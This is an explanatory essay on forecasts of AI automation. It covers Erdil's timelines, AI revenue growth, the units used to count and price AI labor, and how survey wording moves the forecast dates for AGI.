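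In an Epoch AI podcast from early 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then at Epoch AI, suggest a rough rule that tasks tend to be hard for AI when nearly everyone can do them about equally well. Computers needed about 100,000 times more effective compute to get from the level of an average club chess player to that of a world champion. Human brains don't differ in size or energy use by anything like that factor, which suggests that evolution never optimized people for chess. By contrast, almost everyone can pick up a fork or assemble IKEA furniture, and the best people are not enormously better at it than the rest. Barnett thinks we overlook these abilities because nearly everyone has them.

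Remote workers need to notice when a plan is failing and change it. Erdil's example of a model that couldn't do this was Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had seen enough guides to the game to tell a stuck player how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, but when it played the game itself, it got stuck there for 48 hours. Barnett had a similar experience with OpenAI's Operator, which would revisit the same web pages in a loop.

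This affects how much of a job AI does when it masters a task. Erdil expected agents to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but told Patel this would have little economic effect. Even travel agents spend most of their time on other things. Patel replied that the rest of what people do on a computer consists of things like booking a flight. Erdil answered that everything people do in the world consists of body movements, and that the hard part is putting them together.

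Patel also thought the evolutionary argument could support earlier dates. Animals see and move very well but can't do remote work. If the ability to make a long plan and carry it out is what separates people from animals, then it evolved recently, and AI should pick it up quickly. Erdil thought animals already have many of the abilities a good worker needs, and that people pulled ahead largely because language and culture gave them much better material to learn from. He said an AI that combined an animal's competence with the knowledge already in current models might be AGI. It is hard to say who is right, since nobody knows when the ability to do office work evolved.

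Later results fit the paradox reasonably well. It predicts fast progress in math, where AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems, so those results are only weak evidence against Erdil's dates. They still came faster than he expected. He admitted in early 2025 that he had been too pessimistic about math, and he and Besiroglu pointed out at the time that no reasoning model had come up with even a slightly interesting mathematical concept. METR's 27-hour time horizon is stronger evidence against his dates because the tasks require an agent to keep working for a long time, though they are mostly software tasks with checkable answers.

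Besiroglu used this idea to make a rough estimate. In about ten years, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had gained a major new ability about every three years: playing complex games, then using language, then reasoning about math and code. He thought remote work might also need coherence over long periods, agency, and a full understanding of images and sound. If each takes three years, AI will have them all by about 2034. But if each takes three orders of magnitude of compute, AI needs nine more, and he thought compute could grow by only three or four before it took up a sizable share of world output. The later date therefore depends on progress tracking compute more closely than time.

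Patel asked why these abilities couldn't be brought out with little extra compute, as Aschenbrenner expects, since turning a language model into a chatbot or a reasoner had taken perhaps 1 percent more. Besiroglu said that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight. In 2015, it would have required tens of thousands of GPUs, trillions of tokens of text and years of engineering. He thought agency might look equally simple a few years after someone achieved it.

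### Growth through broad automation

None of this would delay AI much if automated researchers could solve the remaining problems themselves. Erdil put the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion over the next decade at about 10 percent. He defined such an explosion as algorithmic progress speeding up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips at most doubles.

Erdil doubts an intelligence explosion partly because research is hard to automate and experiments need compute, but he also gives a less familiar reason. Models of an explosion usually assume that better software cuts the compute AI needs by the same factor at every level of ability. Erdil, who had worked on several attempts to measure software efficiency, thinks this is a poor description. He argues that many of the most important improvements took a lot of compute to discover and are useless in small models.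 A company with a fixed stock of chips could therefore run out of improvements to find, however many researchers it had. He told Patel that someone trying 10 or 15 years ago to predict today's innovations probably wouldn't even have thought of the right kind.

Erdil says these arguments "are not very strong" and that an explosion is about as likely as not if they fail. Combined with his 10 percent, this implies he gave them only about a 20 percent chance of failing, which is more confidence in them than his description suggests.

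He expects the acceleration to come from the whole economy instead. As AI does more ordinary work, output rises, and some of the extra output is spent on chips, power plants and research. Compute and data then grow along with the supply of automated researchers, so no single shortage stops the growth. GATE formally models much the same loop. Besiroglu told Patel that calling this an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and the movement of people into cities.

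Barnett makes a similar point about Amodei's picture of AI as a country of geniuses in a data center. The economy spends very little on biologists, for example, and a great deal on people who organize, maintain and make things. He expects most of AI's value to come from that ordinary work. Some economists would reply that research is worth far more than researchers earn, because everyone benefits from a discovery. Erdil doubts that this is a good reason to expect enormous gains from research alone.

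This view pushes his dates later. If growth speeds up only after AI has automated much of the economy, the speedup can't help bring about that automation. Until then, progress depends on companies buying more chips with the revenue they have. Epoch AI describes how that could become difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing their computing power faster than the world has, partly by taking a larger share of existing supply. Once they use most of that supply, quadrupling their computing power each year would require the industry to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That is feasible only if AI has already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

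Patel replied to Erdil and Besiroglu that an AI company needs to automate only its own research. The best evidence on this since then, METR's assessment of Anthropic, counts partly against Erdil. In his essay, he didn't expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy, but the assessment suggests that it has already begun to. The tenfold speedup in his definition is still a long way off, though, and Anthropic's supply of chips was growing quickly throughout.

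### Different dates at Epoch AI

Erdil's date is his own forecast, though people often cite it as Epoch AI's. The organization has no single view, and its newsletter, which published his essay, carries a notice that posts represent only their authors' views. Erdil wrote that many of his colleagues expected automation sooner.

When Patel asked when a drop-in remote worker would arrive, Erdil said around 2045, meaning an AI that could do everything people do remotely. Besiroglu said to shorten Erdil's timeline by five years, or 20 percent, which gives about 2040.

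Erdil and Barnett disagreed more about when the economy would grow by more than 5 percent a year for a couple of years. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett's median for growth of 30 percent a year was around 20 years away, because he was only 70 to 80 percent sure that even an AI that was as good as people at everything and cheap to run would make the economy grow that fast. Erdil noted that Barnett's dates were about three times as far away as those of someone like Amodei.

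In the same conversation, Erdil put an AI that could do any remote job about 30 years away, down from 40 in November 2023. His essay gives 20 years for nearly the same milestone. The two estimates were made within a few months of each other, so the ten-year difference suggests that his median is very approximate.

All three have since left Epoch AI. Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, and Patel is an investor in it. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google planned to license Mechanize's technology and hire its staff. Erdil is now a researcher at Google DeepMind.

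### Revenue since April 2025

Erdil ended his essay by saying he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept doubling every year or faster for the next eight years. In the first year and a half, revenue has grown at least that fast.

Nvidia's growth had settled at about 70 percent a year after a jump in 2023, but it has since sped up. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Revenue rose by $19.6 billion in the latest quarter alone, which is $78 billion at an annual rate and almost four times the straight-line trend that Erdil described. Data center revenue grew by 110 percent over the year, to about $430 billion at an annual rate.

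From there, $20 trillion is about five and a half doublings away. At one doubling a year, Nvidia reaches that figure in the spring of 2032, as Erdil's simple extrapolation implied. If growth starts to slow now by 30 percent with each doubling, it gets there in 2041. On the same assumptions, the figures Erdil had in early 2025 gave a date of 2055. So a year and a half of growth without the expected slowdown makes the date from his method about 14 years earlier.

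AI companies have grown even faster. At the start of 2025, OpenAI had annualized revenue of $5 billion and Anthropic had $1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that the two companies' combined figure rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Anthropic alone had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI at around $70 billion in November.

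These figures are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year, so a good month can inflate them. Anthropic also warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*. But Erdil has underestimated the labs' revenue before. In 2023 he thought the leading labs might be earning $30 to $100 billion a year in ten years. Anthropic passed the bottom of that range in less than three years. Erdil said in early 2025 that his mistake about revenue had taught him more than any result in math or coding.

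Besiroglu told Patel that $100 billion a year in revenue at OpenAI wouldn't change his mind much, but $500 billion would. Erdil added that people spend trillions on oil without expecting it to transform the economy again.

Erdil's claim about revenue per chip has held up better. The most recent row in this table relies on a projection from Epoch AI, which expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to roughly quadruple their computing power in 2026. The earlier chip counts come from Epoch AI too:

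| Companies and date | Annualized revenue | H100-equivalents | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, start of 2025 | $5 billion | 386,000 | $13,000 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2025 | $30 billion | 2.9 million | $10,000 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026 | $151 billion | 9.3 to 11.7 million | $13,000 to $16,000 |

Revenue rose fivefold in 2026, mostly because of extra chips. Revenue per chip rose by perhaps 25 to 60 percent, with nearly all of that increase at Anthropic. Erdil had thought revenue per chip might fall, but the increase was still far smaller than one would expect if each chip had begun to do a professional's job.

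Revenue per chip is a flawed measure, however, because when a model gets better and its price falls, each chip may do far more work for the same money, with the benefit going to customers. Chip rents suggest that buyers now expect each chip to earn more. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Google is reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GPUs, about twice the going hourly rate. That is $98,000 a year per GPU, and since each does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, Google is paying about $39,000 a year per H100-equivalent. OpenAI and Anthropic earn less than half that from theirs on average. The same essay argues that smarter models will earn more from the same chips, the opposite of what Erdil expected in the near term. One contract during a shortage is weak evidence for this, but revenue per chip is probably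 the number that would change first.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on November 27, is a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Patel had planned it as a debate, but they agreed on more than he expected. They differed mainly on the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, which Erdil put at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50.

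Erdil attributed the gap to the software-only explosion, which he described this time as something like ten years of progress in six months. He thought the evidence was too weak for high confidence in this, and gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening within three years of the conversation.

Kokotajlo thinks that AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, unless something slows them down, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects that acceleration to fairly quickly remove many of the weaknesses that Erdil's dates depend on, including models' need for so much data. If he is right, the number of abilities today's models lack matters much less.

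Erdil now agrees with him much more than he used to. In April 2025 Erdil put the chance of a software-only explosion at about 10 percent over ten years, and he now thinks it is at least that likely within three. His median date for full automation is 2040, five years earlier than the date he gave Patel for remote work. The shift is larger if "full automation" now includes physical jobs, which is unclear from Patel's summary. His median also combines two very different scenarios. He gives about a one-in-five chance to the first, in which AI surpasses every expert within about two years. In the second, AI spreads through the economy over a decade or more.

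They ended with predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. According to Moravec's paradox, both tasks should be hard for AI. In April 2025, Besiroglu had told Patel that he would have a substantial reason to change his mind if an AI could finish an unfamiliar game from Steam.

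## The units in which AI labor is measured and sold

Erdil's threshold for full automation compares spending on AI with what people earn for remote work, as if firms will one day pay for AI labor the way they now pay staff. Executives often describe agents similarly, as co-workers or digital employees, but their companies mostly charge by the user, the token or the finished task. Forecasters use other units. The same agent can seem to supply several times more labor when measured in one unit than in another.

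### One agent counted four ways

Suppose an agent needs one hour for a task that takes a skilled person eight. It succeeds half the time, and someone has to spend an hour checking each attempt. When an attempt fails, a person does the task from scratch. The table shows how much labor the agent supplies in one attempt, and in a working day of eight attempts at eight different tasks:

| Unit | One attempt | Eight attempts | Equivalent in people working eight-hour days |
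|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human hours attempted | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| Human hours delivered | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| Net human hours saved | 3 | 24 | 3 |

Without the agent, the eight tasks would take staff 64 hours. With it, staff spend 8 hours checking its work and 32 hours redoing the failures, which saves 24 hours. A company could honestly describe this agent as one worker, three, four or eight. If the company ran a million of these agents, it could claim to have added 8 million workers, and it would need a million people just to check the results.

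Net hours is the only one of these measures that includes time spent checking the agent's work. If each check took four hours, the agent would save no time, but the other three rows would stay the same. The saving would also disappear if the agent succeeded only one time in eight. If the checker misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure later takes 20 hours to fix, the saving per attempt falls from 3 hours to 2.4.

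The reason the agent fails also matters. If failures are random, a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt and saves another three hours on average. But if the agent fails because half the tasks are beyond its ability, each retry wastes an hour of someone's time.

### What executives have said about AI workers

The best-known unit is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's summary of powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for weeks. It has no body, though it can control laboratory equipment and robots. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

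In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeats this definition and asks readers to imagine the country as 50 million people. The number illustrates a problem for a national security adviser and doesn't come from a count of chips. How much labor he meant is unclear. He writes that AI can work hundreds of times faster than people, then that the country could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. At ten times human speed, 50 million geniuses would do as much thinking as 500 million people who never stopped, or about 2.1 billion people working 40 hours a week. If the 50 million already accounts for speed, the country has only 5 million copies.

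Even the larger figure is a poor guide to what the country would produce. Amodei makes this point in the 2024 essay, comparing intelligence to pilots in an air force that has run out of planes. Cells take time to grow however clever the biologist is, and particle physicists who lack data wouldn't necessarily do much better if they were superintelligent. He also lists laws, people's habits and the unpredictability of some systems as limits, though he expects intelligence to find ways around many of them eventually.

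The word "geniuses" is also a poor fit if, as Barnett thinks, most of AI's value will come from ordinary work. A "country" of AI systems that mostly answer customer emails and fix software could be worth a great deal without being a country of geniuses. In his podcast with Erdil, Barnett adds that Anthropic would be unlikely to spend most of its computing power on AI biologists, because it would collect little of the value of their discoveries.

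Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely to arrive if AI's scaling laws held for another year or two.

In his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations*, Sam Altman described agents that would "eventually feel like virtual co-workers". His example was a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision, have no big new ideas and be surprisingly bad at some things. He then asked readers to imagine 1,000 of these agents, or 1 million, in every field of knowledge work.

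Altman's description is more useful than Amodei's for thinking about present-day agents because it includes supervision. It doesn't specify how much, which matters because an hour of checking per attempt reduced four workers' worth of labor to three in the example above. On METR's software tasks, public models have since passed the couple of days he described, though they fail half the time on tasks of that length.

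Other executives have described AI in terms normally used for employees. In December 2024 Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, launched a new version of its Agentforce product as a "digital labor platform". The following month Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that a company's IT department would become the HR department for its AI agents. Neither statement defines an amount, and there is no unit of digital labor that a firm could count.

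OpenAI now sells something closer to a countable AI employee. Its "dots", which it launched in September 2026, are assistants that users can name and give work to through Slack or Microsoft Teams. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a dot remembers past decisions, works on its own and asks before doing anything sensitive, and that OpenAI plans to let customers assign work to teams of dots. But one dot can spend a day on a project while another unsubscribes its owner from a mailing list, so the number of dots doesn't measure how much work they do.

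In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski, two OpenAI employees giving their own views, write that they began managing teams at the company at age 24, which is "less impressive once you meet our teams". The teams are apparently made up of AI agents. The joke shows how little a headcount means when a manager can add to the team in minutes.

### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | Who uses it | What it counts | What it leaves out |
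|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | AI 2027 and its compute forecast | Instances of a model running at once | Speed and quality, unless the forecaster adds them |
| Worker-equivalents | Epoch AI | Output compared with one person's, on tasks AI can do | Supervision, and every task AI can't do |
| Hours of human work | METR | How long a skilled person takes to do the same task | Checking, and failures if nobody states the success rate |
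| Tokens | AI companies and their customers | Text that a model reads or writes | Whether the text was any use |
| Digital labor | Salesforce | No fixed amount | How much work gets done |
| AI employees | OpenAI, with its dots | Assistants that a customer has set up | How much each one does, and how well |
| Country of geniuses | Amodei | Imaginary people who are better than any expert | Limits on what intelligence can achieve |

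Quality is difficult to include in any of these units. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains that doubling a company's compute for training and running models can more than double output, because the company gets more copies and each copy is more efficient. Counting copies would capture only part of that gain.

Epoch AI deliberately left out how fast each system runs when it estimated 7 million workers. Speed makes no difference to the total amount of work, but it matters a lot to a customer with a deadline, because the agent in the example can finish an eight-hour task in an hour and eight people rarely can.

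Hours of human work are easy for readers to picture, and Amodei uses them too. A footnote to his 2026 essay cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four human hours of work with 50 percent reliability. This figure measures the length of a task the model can manage, not an amount of labor, since a model with a four-hour horizon might do one such task a year or a million a day.

### How companies charge for it

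The oldest pricing method still in wide use is the seat, a monthly fee for each human user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT pricing* lists business seats at $20 or $100 a month for customers who pay annually, with dots included. A firm that replaced half its staff with agents would need half as many seats. This is a bigger concern for Salesforce than for most companies, because it led the software industry's move to per-employee pricing about 25 years ago.

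Developers usually pay by the token, and the price doesn't depend on the quality of the work. On OpenRouter, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol Pro costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI expands Salesforce partnership to add workflows, dots and new plugins* (2026).

If the agent in the example uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, and all of them are billed at the higher price, each attempt costs $8 to $80. If failures are due to chance, a successful result takes two attempts on average, or $16 to $160 in tokens. It also takes two hours of checking, which costs $100 to $200 at the $50 to $100 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for a software engineer. The engineer would charge $400 to $800 to do the whole task. The agent is therefore well worth using, but most of the cost is probably human checking,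 which does not appear on any AI bill.

Charging for each completed task moves the cost of failure to the seller. In *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, Rike and Buchanan (2026) describe how the software company Intercom charged $0.99 for each customer question its agent, Fin, resolved, but expected to spend $1.21. Intercom lost money on every resolved question until its costs fell. In a 2026 survey that Rike and Buchanan cite, 23 percent of companies building AI products charged by results, up from 18 percent six months earlier.

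By August 2026, OpenAI was also letting some large customers pay only when its AI completed a task such as handling a support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Support requests suit this arrangement because there are many of them and they are fairly alike. Buyer and seller would have a harder time agreeing on when an agent had completed a marketing strategy.

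Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026) reports that Salesforce sells Agentforce by credits, conversations, users and resolutions. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, told investors in August that customers could also pay according to the extra revenue or savings the product brought them. According to 董's summary of his remarks in *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”*, Benioff would rather charge $2 for earning a customer $20 or $40 than $2 for completing some calls.

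Charging for results, such as a rise in sales, would measure what customers care about, but it would no longer measure labor. The payments company Stripe warns that a rise in sales may come from a marketing campaign or the time of year, and that customers will argue about who deserves the credit. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, instead offers up to $10 million in credit if a business customer gets less engineering work than it paid for. Someone then has to value that work, and the obvious way is to estimate what engineers would have charged for it.

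### What happened to the $20,000 agent

News reports in March 2025 described a plan by OpenAI to price AI agents like staff. OpenAI had told investors about three kinds of agent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly prepares to launch AI agents*, which relies on a report by The Information. One for "high-income knowledge workers" would cost $2,000 a month, one for software development $10,000, and one for PhD-level research $20,000. OpenAI presented them as direct replacements for highly paid specialists. It also told some investors that agents could eventually bring in 20 to 25 percent of its revenue, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Plots Charging $20,000 a Month For PhD-Level Agents*.

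Not everyone who liked the idea of a $20,000-a-month agent saw it as a replacement for a worker. In *OpenAI mulls 20000 monthly agent for PhD level research*, the software executive Srikrishnan Ganesan justifies the price by imagining that a scientist paid $500,000 a year could do two or even five times as much work with the agent's help. On that view, the customer is paying to make a scientist more productive, and $240,000 a year is cheap if it doubles the output of someone who costs about twice that.

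There is no public sign that OpenAI sold agents at these prices, although it may have agreed something similar privately with large customers. The agents it launched in 2026 are far cheaper. In September, its Pro and Business Premium plans came with dots, one for each user, and OpenAI said it would sell extra ones later but didn't give a price. The new top plan cost $500 a month, a quarter of the price of the cheapest agent in the 2025 report. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended dots to its $20 plan on December 2.

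Altman wrote in *Three Observations*, published a month before the report, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, an agent that cost $20,000 a month in March 2025 would cost about $350 now. Human wages don't usually fall that fast, so they are a poor guide to what an AI of fixed ability will cost.

Competition has also kept prices down. OpenAI has been in a price war with Anthropic, while Meta and the startup Instinct sell rival assistants. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol does demanding everyday tasks for about a seventh of what GPT-6 Astra costs, and that such improvements let it offer dots more widely. A dot is also a much less ambitious product than a PhD-level researcher, so its low price doesn't prove that nobody would pay $20,000 for such a researcher.

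Some users do spend that much, but they pay by the token. By the end of August, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers were going through $20,000 worth of coding agents about every three days. They were using OpenAI's own product, so this is weak evidence of what an outside customer would pay. Still, it suggests that AI companies can charge as much as a salary without selling anything that resembles an employee.

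### Who benefits from counting in employees

A company that sells software by the seat to a billion knowledge workers at $20 a month each would take in $240 billion a year. If it instead sold a billion agents at $2,000 a month each, it would take in $24 trillion a year, about what Erdil thinks the world pays for work that people could do remotely. Changing the unit from seats to agents makes the estimated market a hundred times larger, but the larger estimate assumes that the agents can do the work.

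Comparing AI to workers is useful to a company that needs a lot of money. SoftBank had committed $3 billion to OpenAI's agents when the 2025 plan became public, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Eyes 'PhD-level' AI Agents Priced At $20,000 Per Month*. Forlini cites reports that OpenAI now expects to burn through $45 billion this year and is struggling to raise $20 billion. Investors encourage the comparison too. Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook*, a February 2026 guide for founders, describes AI as more like adding co-workers than adding tools.

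Counting AI labor in workers also lends itself to warnings about unemployment. If a data center holds 50 million workers, the natural inference is that 50 million people will lose their jobs. In his essay on the country of geniuses, Amodei also repeats his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Anthropic has since published a policy framework for job displacement.

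Amodei himself explains why the subtraction doesn't follow. When machines did 90 percent of a farming job, people could do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent, and farm wages rose. In the example above, a firm that needs only eight tasks a day can now do them with five people instead of eight. A firm with a backlog may keep all eight and get much more done.

Amodei expects AI to differ from earlier technologies because it is improving quickly, covers many kinds of thinking, and soon fills the gaps that would have left work for people. He calls it a "general labor substitute for humans". If he is right, it makes sense to measure AI in units of people and to use the wage bill and job losses as comparisons. But this is a prediction about what AI will be able to do, and describing today's agents as employees assumes it is correct.

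None of this shows that Amodei is insincere. He wrote in 2024 that AI companies describing the benefits of their products can sound like propagandists, and that he thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book". Warnings about lost jobs also expose a company to hostility and regulation, which most advertisers try to avoid. But people will often repeat a claim that both helps raise money and supports a warning, whether or not the number behind it is reliable.

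### The case for keeping these units

Epoch AI, which doesn't sell agents, counts digital workers because economic growth depends partly on the supply of labor. The human population can't double in a year, but AI companies have been doubling their stocks of chips. If those chips could fully replace workers, the workforce would grow many times faster than it ever has. A forecaster who counted only tokens or dollars could easily miss how unusual that would be.

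The amount of work done per token or per dollar also changes from year to year. A million tokens from GPT-6.2 Sol can do far more than a million from GPT-4, and a dollar buys far more AI than it did when GPT-4 was current. The time a skilled person needs to debug a particular program changes much less, so AI labor in 2024 and 2026 can be compared in human hours.

Managers have a more practical reason to think in people and hours. They can't use a price per million tokens to decide which work to hand over, how many staff to keep for checking, or what to do when the agent fails.

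Net hours saved on a named type of task would be the best unit for that purpose, but it is also the hardest to measure. It requires knowing how long the work would have taken without AI, which people are bad at estimating, even for their own jobs. A careful test would give similar tasks to staff with and without the agent and count the time spent checking and fixing the agent's work. Counting hours attempted requires only a list of tasks and a guess at how long each one takes a person, which is probably why that unit appears much more often.

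## How the forecast changes when the definition changes

The wording of a milestone can move its forecast date by decades, even when similar people answer in the same month. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers from October 2023. Their combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for machines that can do every task, but not until 2116 for the automation of every occupation.

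### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 to take part. About 15 percent, or 2,778 researchers, replied. They randomly assigned each person one version of the question, so the two groups should have been similar. 1,714 people answered about "high-level machine intelligence" and 774 about "full automation of labor".

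High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that someone could build machines that do any job better and more cheaply than people. For both definitions, respondents were told to ignore jobs that inherently require a human, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

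On a plain reading, the forecast date for automating all occupations should be no later than the date for automating all tasks. A LessWrong post, *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, reports that Grace originally meant "task" broadly enough to cover a whole occupation. Under that definition, a machine that can do every task can also do every job.

Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves, so the two dates are not typical answers. The average curve reaches 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, but it reaches 10 percent only a decade apart, in 2027 and 2037. The difference between the wordings therefore comes mainly from how long people expect the last tasks or jobs to take to automate, and a minority who expect some jobs to take centuries can make the 50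 percent date much later.

The same survey gives a sense of how large this effect is:

| Difference between the answers | Effect on the 50 percent date |
|---|---|
| Every occupation, compared with every task | 69 years later |
| Giving the chance by a fixed year, compared with giving the year for a fixed chance | 17 years later |
| Answering in 2022, compared with 2023 | 13 years later |
| First degree from outside Asia, compared with Asia | 11 years later |

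Every row except the first is about high-level machine intelligence. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and they moved the forecast much less than replacing "task" with "occupation" in the definition did.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, but they suggest several possible reasons. They told only the task group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the main question, they asked the occupation group about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked for an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or thought about adoption despite the instruction not to.

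The order of the questions seems the most plausible of these explanations. The date for automating everything depends on whatever is hardest to automate, and only the occupation group had just been thinking of an example of hard-to-automate work. If that is the reason, the later date may be the more considered one, though the survey isn't enough to tell.

The most common category among the examples was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. This is odd because AI 2027 predicts that computer and mathematical work will be automated first. The respondents may have been thinking of their own jobs.

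### How other surveys compare

The gap appears every time Grace and her colleagues run the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which 352 researchers answered. Their combined forecast put full automation of labor 122 years away.

| Combined forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent chance, every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
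| 50 percent chance, every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10 percent chance, every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50 percent chance, every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50 percent dates | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as coming soon.

Other surveys define human-level machine intelligence differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a 2019 survey, defines it as machines that collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, using a list of tasks from O*NET. This definition drops the requirements that machines be better at every task and that they be cheaper, so an earlier date under it would not necessarily mean that the respondents were more optimistic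 about AI.

Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a later survey in which half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90 percent by 2040. It loosely describes them as junior AI professionals whose views are fairly common among people who work on AI safety. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a combined forecast can change simply because different people are forecasting. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023, when they added four venues, and found that researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the other researchers.

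None of these dates deserves much confidence as a prediction. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three.

### What the 2026 panel forecast

The most recent large forecast comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The median date for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

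To count as AGI here, an AI system must meet three conditions:

- It is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

A footnote describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is harder to meet on each task but perhaps easier to meet across jobs, since a "vast majority" of tasks could leave out some occupations entirely.

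The dates are also conditional. The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then asked in which year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that it would happen and, if it did, a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. After accounting for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, the chance by 2050 is about 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent around 2057, if the medians are roughly treated as one person's forecast.

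Forecasts of what a panel will agree on can mislead. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticized an earlier question, which asked what percentage of panelists would describe progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The institute had reported the answers as probabilities. But someone certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 23 percent for "rapid" if they expected 23 percent of the panel to call it that. The institute corrected its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question asks for a probability, but it still concerns the panel's opinion, which could lag behind the technology by years.

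The panel's 2050 date for AGI is therefore not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's dates for an automated coder, which in April were mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Both forecasts could easily be right. An automated coder has to do only one job at one company, and it counts even if the company doesn't sell it and nobody outside agrees that it exists. The panel's AGI has to beat very good professionals in every desk job, including law, accounting and teaching, so one occupation that is hard to automate can delay the date.

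In the same survey, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The same people's forecasts for all non-physical work were about 20 years later.

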